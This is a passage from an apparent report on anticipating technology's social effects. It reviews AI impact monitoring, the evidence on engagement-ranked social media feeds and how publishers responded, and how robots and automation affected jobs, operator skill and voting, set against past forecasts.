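Once everyone uses a product, no comparison group remains, so researchers have to rely on monitoring to detect its effects. People currently monitor AI's social effects in three main ways.

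*Usage data* come from AI companies. Anthropic, for example, publishes analyses of how people use its models at work and what that may mean for the labour market. These records are large and recent, but they leave out the estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI, and indirect harms can also affect them.

*Field tests* measure what happens to people who use AI in real conditions. As with drug trials, researchers can start with a few volunteers and expand gradually. Field tests can detect effects on learning or mental health, but they have the same problem with scale as a 1% trial.

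Incident records collect reports of particular harms. They work best for events with a date and an obvious link to AI, such as fake sexual images or cyberattacks. They are less likely to capture indirect harms, such as a shortage of cheap phones, because the people affected are unlikely to file a report about AI.

Public conversation is another source of early warnings. Dai and colleagues (2026) found that posts about emotional dependence rose sharply on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. That lead time could be very useful to a company that can change its product in a day. But the researchers already knew which subject had turned out to matter, and someone monitoring the forum at the time might not have noticed it.

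More than 100 researchers, developers and officials contributed to a list of priorities for AI safety research after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They judged that far too little current research tries to predict AI's effects on society, and that AI developers rarely use the structured risk analysis common in aviation and nuclear safety. They called for better measurement of real-world harm, gradual trials of effects on mental health, and shared reporting of incidents. They also made society's ability to withstand harm a separate research area, because attempts to prevent harm had left gaps.

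Their list includes jobs, inequality and market concentration as subjects for field tests. But their seven policy areas for the most urgent priorities are mostly about misuse, unsafe products and loss of control, and none is about employment, electricity or the news.

For indirect harms, it may be better to monitor the shared system than the AI. IDC measured the phone shortage through its quarterly count of shipments, which it would have made even without AI. A government could similarly track first jobs, household electricity bills and the number of reporters in each town. Bauer proposed indicators of this kind in 1966. These indicators won't show why something changed, so someone has to investigate before deciding what to do.

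False alarms limit how much a government can monitor. If it tracks 100 indicators and investigates any monthly figure that ordinary variation would produce only 1% of the time, it will investigate about one false alarm a month. If it waits for two such figures in a row, and the months are independent, it will have about one false alarm every eight years, but it will also find each real problem at least a month later. Waiting makes sense for a slow change in hiring, but not when a chatbot update is hurting people now.

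## Could the effects of recommender systems have been foreseen?

In 2006, a government choosing which shared systems to monitor would have been unlikely to pick Facebook, a website for American students with about ten million users. That September, Facebook launched News Feed, a page of software-selected updates about each user's friends. News Feed became the best-known *recommender system*, software that selects and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting the user's response. Most large platforms now rank posts by *engagement*, placing a post higher if the software predicts that the user will click, reply, share or keep watching. The main alternative is a *chronological feed*, which shows the newest posts from the accounts someone follows.

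Ranking can change the people who read the feed, and also what newspapers, politicians and video makers produce, because they learn which posts spread furthest. This can indirectly harm even people who have never opened Facebook, because their newspapers may become angrier and their politicians ruder. There is good evidence about what engagement ranking shows people, mixed evidence about how it affects them, and surprisingly little about how producers respond.

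### What engagement ranking amplifies

The most detailed audit is of Twitter (now X). For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order.

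The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a ranked tweet would be angrier than a chronological one about 63% of the time. For political tweets the gap was 0.75 standard deviations, which would make the ranked tweet angrier about 70% of the time. Ranked tweets were also more hostile to the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, so the ranking wasn't simply giving people the political tweets they wanted.

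Asking people what they want also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

Posts that provoke anger may rank highly because people reply to them and the software counts replies as a sign of interest. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the users' answers to a questionnaire about their values. Petrova reports in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026) that the ranking favoured posts that conflicted with those values, possibly because of such replies. The effect was stronger among Democrats, according to 24matins' *X pousse les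 contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026). X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the company had since cut such posts by a factor of ten, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026). Outsiders would need fresh data from X to check his claim.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds, so they knew exactly how each one worked. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American partisans used one of three randomly assigned feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement feed amplified moralised, emotional and toxic political posts. A redesigned feed that gave less weight to extreme political users reduced that amplification, and people enjoyed the platform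 about as much.

Whether ranking also favours one political side seems to depend on the platform and the year. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter gave 51 far-left participants about 22% more exposure to far-left accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that in summer 2023 conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one, liberal posts were 3% more likely, and posts from news organisations were 58% less likely.

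### What a ranked feed does to its readers

In several experiments, researchers have changed people's feeds at random and then measured their attitudes. Before the 2020 American election, Meta let academics give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues switched X's ranking on or off without the company's help. In summer 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down people's X feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). Warmth in the table runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

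| Experiment | People and length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, three months | Ranking off | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206, seven weeks | Ranking on | Policy priorities 0.11 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759, seven weeks | Ranking off | None detected |
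| Piccardi and colleagues | 727, ten days | 91% fewer hostile political posts | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529, ten days | 23% more hostile political posts | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386, six months | Five new rankings, pooled | Gap in warmth between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

In the 2020 trials, users with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and, on Facebook, saw less abuse but more posts from untrustworthy sources. Companion trials removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes measurably affected how people felt about the other party. Given these results, switching off ranking is unlikely to have large, quick effects on attitudes. However, around the election Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation, so the comparison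 group wasn't using its usual feed.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest another reason for the null result. When they switched on ranking for some users, those users began to follow conservative activists. If these users had gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who have used a ranked feed for years already follow accounts it helped them choose, so turning it off comes too late to undo the effect.

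That explanation is plausible, but there is fairly little evidence for it. Only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. They were older and better educated than the rest, and might respond differently in ways that nobody measured. The shift also came mainly from Republicans and independents, on one platform, a few months after Elon Musk bought it. Switching feeds in either direction did not change how warmly people felt towards the parties.

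Piccardi and colleagues did change partisan hostility, perhaps because they targeted the most hostile posts rather than the ranking as a whole. They compare their two-degree effects to about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. That comparison makes the effects seem larger than they are, because the rise has been slow. Stray and colleagues found a 1.5-degree effect, which would equal two and a half years of the rise, yet their overall index of polarisation fell by only 0.03 standard deviations. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. People using the new rankings spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so calmer feeds do not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

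Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured equilibrium effects, because users had months to get used to the new feeds. At most, this is true of the users. An experiment on 9,386 people is too small to make newspapers rewrite their headlines, so it left out the responses of producers, as trials on individual users generally do. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, partly because creators would then have a reason to respond. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that such responses could explain how weak effects on individual readers coexist with serious damage to the supply of information. This is possible, but researchers still need to show that the supply changed.

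### How publishers and politicians responded

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". It wanted people to talk to friends and family more and to scroll passively less. Documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed in 2021 show that a like counted one point, an emoji reaction such as "angry" five, and a long comment 30.

According to the same documents, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them. A Polish party's social media team told the company that, by its estimate, the change had taken its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Facebook's researchers concluded that publishers and parties were shifting towards outrage.

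Such direct testimony from the people who adapted is rare, but they had a reason to blame Facebook for their own tone, and the Polish figure is an estimate, not a count of posts. Newspapers provide a better test. In July 2022 Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in users' feeds. American newspapers' online headlines then moved closer in political slant to their print headlines, which suggests that some of the extra slant had been meant to do well on Facebook. The online headlines remained just as negative, so Facebook's ranking probably wasn't responsible for all of the difference between online and print.

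Ordinary users adapt too. In 2021, Brady and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. Those likes and shares came from other people, but a ranking that shows outrage to more people increases them.

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, modelled the 2018 change. Their platform ranks each article by a popularity score:

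popularity = clicks + η × highlights

A highlight is a like or a share, and η is the extra weight the platform gives it. Suppose a measured article gets 100 clicks and 5 shares, and an angry one gets 80 clicks and 20 shares (the numbers are invented). If η is 0, the measured article scores higher, by 100 to 80. If η is 5, the angry one scores higher, by 180 to 125. It then moves up the page, where more people click on it, and its lead grows.

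In the model, people with extreme views are more likely to share articles, an assumption that earlier research supports. A higher η therefore increases engagement, but also polarisation and the distance between what people read and the truth. The articles do not change in the model, so any effects of publishers' responses would be additional.

Germano and colleagues also used surveys from Italy and the United States. After the 2018 change, people who got political information online, especially from Facebook, became more extreme and more hostile to the other side, compared with people who didn't. Unlike the experiments, this comparison captures a change to the whole platform. But it can't separate the effect of the ranking from other things that affected Facebook users at the time, such as Italy's bitter general election in March 2018.

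At least on politics, users in the Twitter audit disagreed with a possible defense of the platforms, that publishers were only giving readers what they wanted. *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, by Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason to doubt this defense. In its model, people who spread misinformation can choose strategies that make engagement a misleading guide to readers' preferences.

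### The dispute over teenagers

Depression and self-harm among American teenagers began to rise in about 2012. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames mainly smartphones and social media. Another psychologist, Candice Odgers, replies that most of the evidence consists of small correlations, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. In the best-known critical analysis, published in 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being.

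Most experiments on social media involve adults. In 2020 economists paid Facebook and Instagram users to leave for six weeks before the American election. Leaving Facebook improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04, with a larger effect among young women who left Instagram. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population, which did not rule out serious harm to some of them. In Facebook's internal research, about a third of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

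Hardly any of this research isolates the effect of ranking, and the strongest evidence of harm to young people points to a different cause. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook early with those that got it later, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.09 standard deviations. Facebook reached most of those colleges before News Feed existed, so comparison with classmates may have been enough to cause the harm.

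In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that 169 people in Pittsburgh became slightly lonelier and more depressed as they used the internet more. When the researchers followed up in 2002, most of the effect had disappeared. An assessor in 2006 could reasonably have dismissed this early warning as a false alarm.

### Warnings from 1996 to 2011

Concern about personalised media is older than Facebook. In 1996 Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson modelled what happens when the internet removes distance as a limit on whom people can reach. People still have limited attention, so those who prefer people like themselves can spend all their time with them. They called this outcome "cyberbalkans". They also showed that people who prefer variety would mix more than before, so their forecast depended on what people prefer. It has held up fairly well, since the accounts that people choose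 to follow still determine much of what they see.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein added in *Republic.com* (2001) that when like-minded people discuss a subject, they tend to end up with more extreme views than they started with. Psychologists have found this *group polarisation* many times in face-to-face groups. But Sunstein expected people to filter out their opponents, and on X they seem to meet opponents often and argue with them.

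The Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in February 2006, most closely resembled a ranking system. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw no information about other people's choices. Others entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often people in that world had downloaded each song. Seeing the download counts made the hits bigger, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly, but a song's success depended only partly on its quality.

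The finding of *herding* has held up well. Matias and Wright describe a 2014 case on Reddit in which people clicked on stolen intimate photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence, and the ranking then showed the photographs to more people. The theft was misuse, but the larger audience came from ordinary clicks and software that worked as designed. The Music Lab experiment didn't concern anger or politics, and the musicians had no chance to write new songs to suit the rankings.

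Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) warned that software was hiding disagreement without telling anyone. Pariser had noticed conservative friends vanishing from his Facebook feed because he clicked on their links less often than on liberal ones. A strong version of the idea, in which ranking seals people off from other views and so makes them extreme, has done badly:

- On X, ranking raised conservative posts from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political content that Democrats saw.
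- *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes experiments on gun policy and the minimum wage, in which slanted video recommendations did little to change people's opinions.
- People who watch extremist YouTube channels often arrive through subscriptions and links from other sites, as Milli and colleagues note.

A weaker version of the claim may be true of Facebook. Germano and colleagues cite a study of about 208 million American users in which Facebook's ranking increased the separation between liberal and conservative audiences. But in the 2020 trials, separation in what people read did not produce measurable hostility.

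Pariser also described newsrooms that watched each story's traffic on a large screen, which is similar to the response Facebook heard about in 2018. The three earlier warnings were mainly about audiences, the part of the problem for which the later evidence is most mixed, and mostly left out producers.

### An assessor in September 2006

To foresee the harm, someone assessing News Feed in the month it launched would have had to predict that publishers and politicians would make angrier material because the ranking rewarded it, and that public debate would suffer.

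It was already well known that producers tailor content to whatever brings them an audience. Television networks had chased ratings for decades, and by 2006 an industry existed to help websites climb Google's rankings. But Facebook had no pages for publishers until 2007 and no Like button until 2009. To predict the same effect there, someone would first have had to foresee that a student directory would become a main source of news.

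Public attention also focused on a different worry, privacy. Within days of News Feed's launch, about 700,000 users joined a protest against it because it announced their activities to everyone they knew. Users had quickly noticed a real problem, but it was a direct effect of the feed. Facebook added privacy controls and kept the feed.

Two attempts at foresight from 2004 show what was possible. In *EPIC 2014*, a short film by Robin Sloan and Matt Thompson, software assembles personalised news for everyone and pays contributors by popularity. For many people the result is shallow, sensational and often untrue. The film got the incentive right, though it gave the central role to a merged Google and Amazon. The Pew Internet Project asked nearly 1,300 experts whether, by 2014, people would use the internet to filter out opposing political views and so deepen polarisation. About a third agreed,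 and half disagreed or disputed the premise. The sceptics look roughly right about filtering, but Pew didn't ask them what publishers would do.

The table gives a judgement on each method, for an assessor with only the evidence of 2006.

| Method | Was the knowledge available? | Would it have produced the chain? | Would it have stood out? | Could anyone have acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment office | Yes, from television and search | Unlikely, as no committee would ask about a student website | No, privacy came first | Legislators, but with no obvious remedy |
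| Scenarios | Yes | Yes, *EPIC 2014* came close | Perhaps to news companies | Publishers could prepare, not prevent it |
| Futures wheel | Yes | Probably, in an outer ring | No, among a hundred others | Facebook |
| Role-play | Yes | Probably, if someone played an editor | Probably | Facebook |
| Modelling | Partly, as nobody knew who would share what | Only if the analyst included sharing | Yes | Facebook, by choosing the weights |
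| Expert forecast | Yes | No, someone must ask the question first | No | Nobody in particular |
| Monitoring | Not until publishers joined | Yes, by 2018 or 2019 | Yes, inside Facebook | Facebook, after habits had formed |

Role-play looks like the best of these methods for foreseeing the effects of recommender systems, but partly because we now know which roles to include. An editor is an obvious choice today, but in 2006 the organisers would more likely have invited a student, a parent and a privacy lawyer.

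The effects were far easier to foresee at the end of 2017. Publishers and parties already depended on Facebook, and the company was about to change what it rewarded. Germano and colleagues quote Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, telling a journalist in 2018 that the change would favor news people shared and discussed over news they only read. An editor could have worked out in an afternoon how to respond. A short role-play before the change would probably have been more useful than a long study in 2006, because there were only two or three causal steps left to predict and the company that controlled the first was deciding what to do.

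Facebook could also act, and it eventually reduced the weight of predicted reshares for political and health posts. In 2020 it also set the value of the "angry" reaction to zero. After the second change, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active. But according to an internal note, Mark Zuckerberg didn't want to reduce the weight of predicted reshares for other subjects if doing so reduced engagement much. No outside body could require Facebook to look for such effects until the EU's Digital Services Act.

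### Instagram and the second round of adaptation

Instagram's 2012 restrictions on searches for self-harm and eating disorders are a test of whether anyone could have foreseen how people would adapt to a remedy. Matias and Wright take the case from a 2016 study by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues, based on 2.5 million posts that promoted eating disorders. When Instagram blocked a tag, users changed the spelling, so "thighgap" became "thyghgapp". The spellings grew stranger over time. Posts that used them attracted 15 to 30% more likes and comments, and expressed more self-harm.

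Instagram could have foreseen that users would evade its restrictions by changing spellings. Spammers had been misspelling drug names for years to get past email filters. Similar communities had also adapted in 2001, when Yahoo removed pro-anorexia websites and many reopened elsewhere under less obvious names. Anyone who spent ten minutes acting as a committed user would have tried another spelling, and Instagram could then have watched for variants from the first day.

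The rise in engagement was much harder to predict, and it isn't clear that the restrictions caused it. The most committed members may have been the most likely to learn the new spellings, which would make posts using them look more popular and more extreme even if nobody's behaviour had become worse. Chancellor and colleagues also couldn't count the people who searched for a blocked tag, found nothing and gave up. Matias and Wright may be right that the restrictions made Instagram more harmful, but the evidence doesn't establish that. An assessor could have told Instagram that users would evade the restrictions, but not whether the restrictions would do more good than harm.

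### Andrews on News Feed

Andrews also asked which approaches could have helped people anticipate News Feed's effects, and concluded that analogy, reflection and observation had some value but testing did not.

The case for analogy is weak. Andrews cites an early comparison with the printing press, which suggested that social media would bring both good and bad changes, as nearly every invention does. Search engines and television ratings were much better analogies, because they involved producers competing for a ranking.

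The 2018 documents support what Andrews says about reflection and observation. Facebook's staff heard about the parties' response and understood the cause within about a year. Andrews also notes that companies rarely share such findings and that people who reflect on their work often have to leave first, as Haugen did. Elsewhere he writes that ranking has spurred hyper-partisanship, misinformation and violence on an unprecedented scale. The audits support part of this, but the experiments have found small or no effects on partisan feeling, and no trial has separated ranking's contribution to violence from its other causes.

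Testing failed mainly because companies compared individual users and measured engagement, which can't reveal how an editor will respond. The Music Lab experiment had already shown in 2006 that researchers could instead compare whole groups of users kept separate from one another. Facebook did something similar with countries in October 2017, when it moved publishers' posts out of the main feed in six of them, including Slovakia, Bolivia and Sri Lanka. Local publishers lost much of their audience within days and complained publicly, and Facebook ended the test the following March. The experiment was crude, and the journalists it affected had never agreed to it, but it revealed an effect on producers that a trial on 1% of users would have missed.

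## Could the effects of automation have been foreseen?

Facebook's test in six countries was informative because it changed the feed for everyone in a place at once. Nobody has randomly assigned robots to whole towns, but some American towns made cars in 1990 and others didn't, so robots were adopted very unevenly and economists can compare the places. Automation is also a better test of foresight than News Feed, because people have published detailed forecasts of its effects since the 1960s and enough time has passed to check most of them.

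Those forecasts mostly concerned the total number of jobs in the economy, but the best-documented harms are lost jobs and wages in particular places and lost skill among people who supervise machines. Researchers have also linked automation to changes in how people vote.

### Robots, jobs and wages

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that can do several manual tasks, such as welding and painting, without an operator. The number in the United States and western Europe rose fourfold between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated what this did to American workers in four steps:

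1. For each of 19 industries, they measured how quickly robots spread in European countries that were ahead of the United States.
2. For each American *commuting zone*, an area where people both live and work, they found what share of workers each industry employed before the robots came.
3. They combined the two to get the zone's exposure to robots.
4. They compared changes in jobs and wages between more and less exposed zones.

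Suppose robots increase by 20 per thousand workers in car making and not at all elsewhere (the numbers are invented). A town with 20% of its workers in car making has an exposure of 0.2 × 20 = 4 robots per thousand workers, while a town with 1% has an exposure of 0.2.

The European figures help show whether robots caused the job losses. An American car maker might buy robots because it was already in trouble, and that trouble could explain the lost jobs. Robot purchases in Europe don't depend on that firm's problems. A shock that hit the same industry everywhere could still distort the results, so Acemoglu and Restrepo checked that exposed zones hadn't already been declining between 1970 and 1990. They also found similar results when they left out the car industry or accounted for Chinese imports.

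"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of a commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%. The fall in employment is equivalent to about six jobs per robot. Some of these jobs were nowhere near a robot, in shops, construction and personal services, and were lost because people with less money spend less locally.

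For the country as a whole, the estimated losses fall to 0.2 points for employment, 0.42% for wages and 3.3 jobs per robot, because robots also make goods cheaper and raise profits elsewhere. A comparison between zones can't detect a benefit that every zone shares, so these national figures depend on a model of trade between zones. An earlier version, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2017), gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment, which better reflects the uncertainty.

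The United States added about one robot per thousand workers over this period. In a workforce of roughly 130 million, that is 130,000 robots and about 430,000 lost jobs. American employers typically hire that many people in three days. But the losses were concentrated in places like Detroit, which Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* singles out. A welder laid off there had few similar employers left to try.

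### Why the sign can change

Robots don't have to reduce employment. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, before they add trade between zones, the proportional change in an industry's employment is:

−Δθ/(1 − θ) + (1/α) × change in local output − (σ + 1/α − 1) × change in the product's price

Here θ is the share of tasks that robots do, α is the weight of those tasks in production (buildings and other equipment make up the rest), and σ measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. The first term is the *displacement effect*, the work that robots take over. The second is the *productivity effect*, the extra demand for labour when the economy grows. The third arises because people buy more of a product when its price falls.

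Suppose robots' share of an industry's tasks rises from 20% to 24%, with α at two thirds and σ at 1 (these numbers are again invented). Displacement cuts employment by 0.04/0.8, or 5%. If local output rises by 1% and the price falls by 1%, each change adds 1.5% to employment, and the industry ends up with 2% fewer workers. If output rises by 3% instead, it ends up with 1% more.

Studies of other countries have found different effects. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages without clearly reducing total employment, though less skilled workers fared worse. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots had no effect on total employment between 1994 and 2014, because new service jobs made up for losses in manufacturing. German factory workers mostly kept their employer and changed tasks. The jobs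 that disappeared were ones young people would otherwise have taken, so counting layoffs would have missed almost all of the harm.

Studies of individual firms can make automation's effect on jobs seem much better. Spanish and French manufacturers that bought robots generally hired more people afterwards, but their competitors shrank, and in France the job losses outweighed the gains. A manager may be right that robots created jobs at the company, even if workers at a rival that never bought robots lost their jobs as a result.

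### Bainbridge's argument about skill

In Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered people who oversee automatic equipment in chemical plants and aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers think people are unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator gets the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate.
2. These are mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
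3. Physical skills fade without practice. An expert who has only watched for years may overcorrect like a beginner, and then can't tell whether the plant or the correction is at fault.
4. Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.
5. Even a well-motivated person can't watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.
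6. The machine hands over control when something unusual is wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than average.

The most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training operators, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge noted a worry that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

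She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. She knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present, perhaps because the operators also understood the problem.

Evidence from aviation supports most of this argument. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised, but they often struggled to keep track of their position without the map display or to recognise a failed instrument. However, a larger German study found poorer hand-flying among long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings. So premise 4 looks more secure than premise 3, at least for people who learned the physical skill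 thoroughly.

The Air France crash of 2009 closely matches her account. Ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. A co-pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Still, flying became much safer over the decades in which cockpits became automated, so this harm came alongside a large overall gain.

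A more recent and less certain case comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after.

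A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and is probably not due to chance. But nobody assigned patients at random, so those examined without the AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the earlier rate, although such AI generally helps in randomised trials. Something besides the doctors' skill may therefore have changed, such as the patients or the workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. Doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse.

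### How exposed regions voted

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Someone's current job is a poor measure of their exposure to automation, since a former welder who now drives a taxi would look unaffected. The researchers therefore used people's age, sex, education and region to estimate which jobs they would probably have held under the region's older pattern of employment. They combined these estimates with the pace of robot adoption in each country, and used adoption in other countries to filter out purely national causes. More exposed people were more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

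Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared local labour markets in the 2016 US presidential election. Support for Donald Trump was higher where there were more robots, even after they allowed for trade and offshoring. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots hadn't grown in the years just before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so many other influences, even small ones, could also have decided the results there.

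Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll found that in Britain, workers with middling or high qualifications gained from computers at work, and that those who gained became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or the governing party. This is compatible with the results on robots, because robots and office computers affect different people, but it shows that automation doesn't always turn voters against the established parties.

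Whether the outcome of voting for these parties was a harm depends on one's politics. Either way, the finding suggests that robots in a few factories can influence a national government, and so affect people far from any robot.

### What the forecasters expected

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost without limit while needing ever fewer workers, so the government should guarantee everyone an income. The memorandum was right that machines would displace people but badly wrong about the scale and timing. American unemployment fell to 3.5% by 1969, and employment doubled from about 70 million in 1964 to more than 140 million in 2007.

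Congress set up a commission on automation the same year. It reported in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed the recent high unemployment mainly on weak demand. In its account, machines helped to determine who lost a job, but growth in the whole economy determined how many people were out of work. That was a much better account of the mechanism and of the next decade, although the commission had the advantage of reporting after unemployment had already fallen below 4%. Its projections covered national industries and occupations, so a town that depended on car manufacturing could learn little from them about its own future. But the commission did propose public jobs, an income floor and help with moving for people who lost out.

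The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) was the first of these forecasts to identify the right regions. The office drew on case studies, workshops and factory visits. It expected no massive change in national employment during the 1980s, but warned that automation could worsen unemployment in the East North Central and Middle Atlantic states, where metalworking was concentrated. All three states in the 2016 calculation are in those regions, Michigan and Wisconsin in the first and Pennsylvania in the second.

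The office also foresaw which workers would have trouble. It expected demand to fall for assemblers, labourers and clerks, and to rise for engineers and repairers. It noted that a welder who only did spot welding was easier to replace than one with several tasks, and that robot makers would hire few of the workers robots displaced. Its long-run forecast was weaker. It called the potential effect on jobs "enormous", which is too vague to check, and did not mention voting in its summary of findings.

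A chapter of the same report, *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, covered a subject close to Bainbridge's. Its researchers visited three large manufacturers and seven small metalworking shops. They found that maintenance had become more challenging, but operating a computer-controlled machine tool was often less challenging, particularly for skilled people who didn't write its programs. The office treated the less challenging work mostly as a problem of boredom and stress, while Bainbridge was more concerned with what a bored operator would be unable to do in an emergency.

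A later report from the office, *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), used a three-stage model that its project director, Vary Coates, had helped to develop and already used in the submarine telegraph study. A new machine first replaces an old one (*substitution*). The organisation then rearranges itself around the machine (*adaptation*), and finally starts doing things that were impossible before (*transformation*). The model is close to a theory of indirect effects. The office admitted it couldn't say how quickly the stages would come, but it noticed that firms could computerise in small, cheap steps. Adoption might therefore be quick and occur everywhere at once, leaving displaced clerks with no unaffected industry or region to move to. The report advised officials to start monitoring, and gave a whole chapter to American firms sending data entry to countries with lower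 wages, decades before offshore call centres became a large industry.

The best-known recent forecast is Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's, from 2013. They asked machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, based on the skills it requires. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers. They thought machines might be able to do these jobs within "a decade or two", but didn't predict how many employers would use them.

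Many readers took the 47% estimate as a forecast of unemployment. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that such estimates leave out how other industries and occupations respond. In 2016, Melanie Arntz and colleagues also objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks. When Arntz's team rated individual workers' tasks instead of whole occupations, they found that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

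A later check by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that employment rose in all 21 countries it examined between 2012 and 2019. It rose by about 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. The ranking therefore helped predict which jobs would lag, but the headline number was a poor guide to how many would disappear. The two decades Frey and Osborne's forecast covers aren't over, and they were wrong about some of the jobs they rated safest. They gave writers and software developers about a 4% chance of automation, and AI now does much of that work.

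### Could each method have found the harm?

By 1965 people knew that machines could ruin a region's economy. Employment in American soft-coal mining had fallen by about two thirds since 1950, partly because of mechanisation and partly because railways and households had stopped burning coal. Congress passed a law to help Appalachia in 1965. But few factories had robots then, so nobody could say which region would be next. By 1985 car makers were buying many robots, so it was easy to identify regions at risk by looking up where the car plants were.

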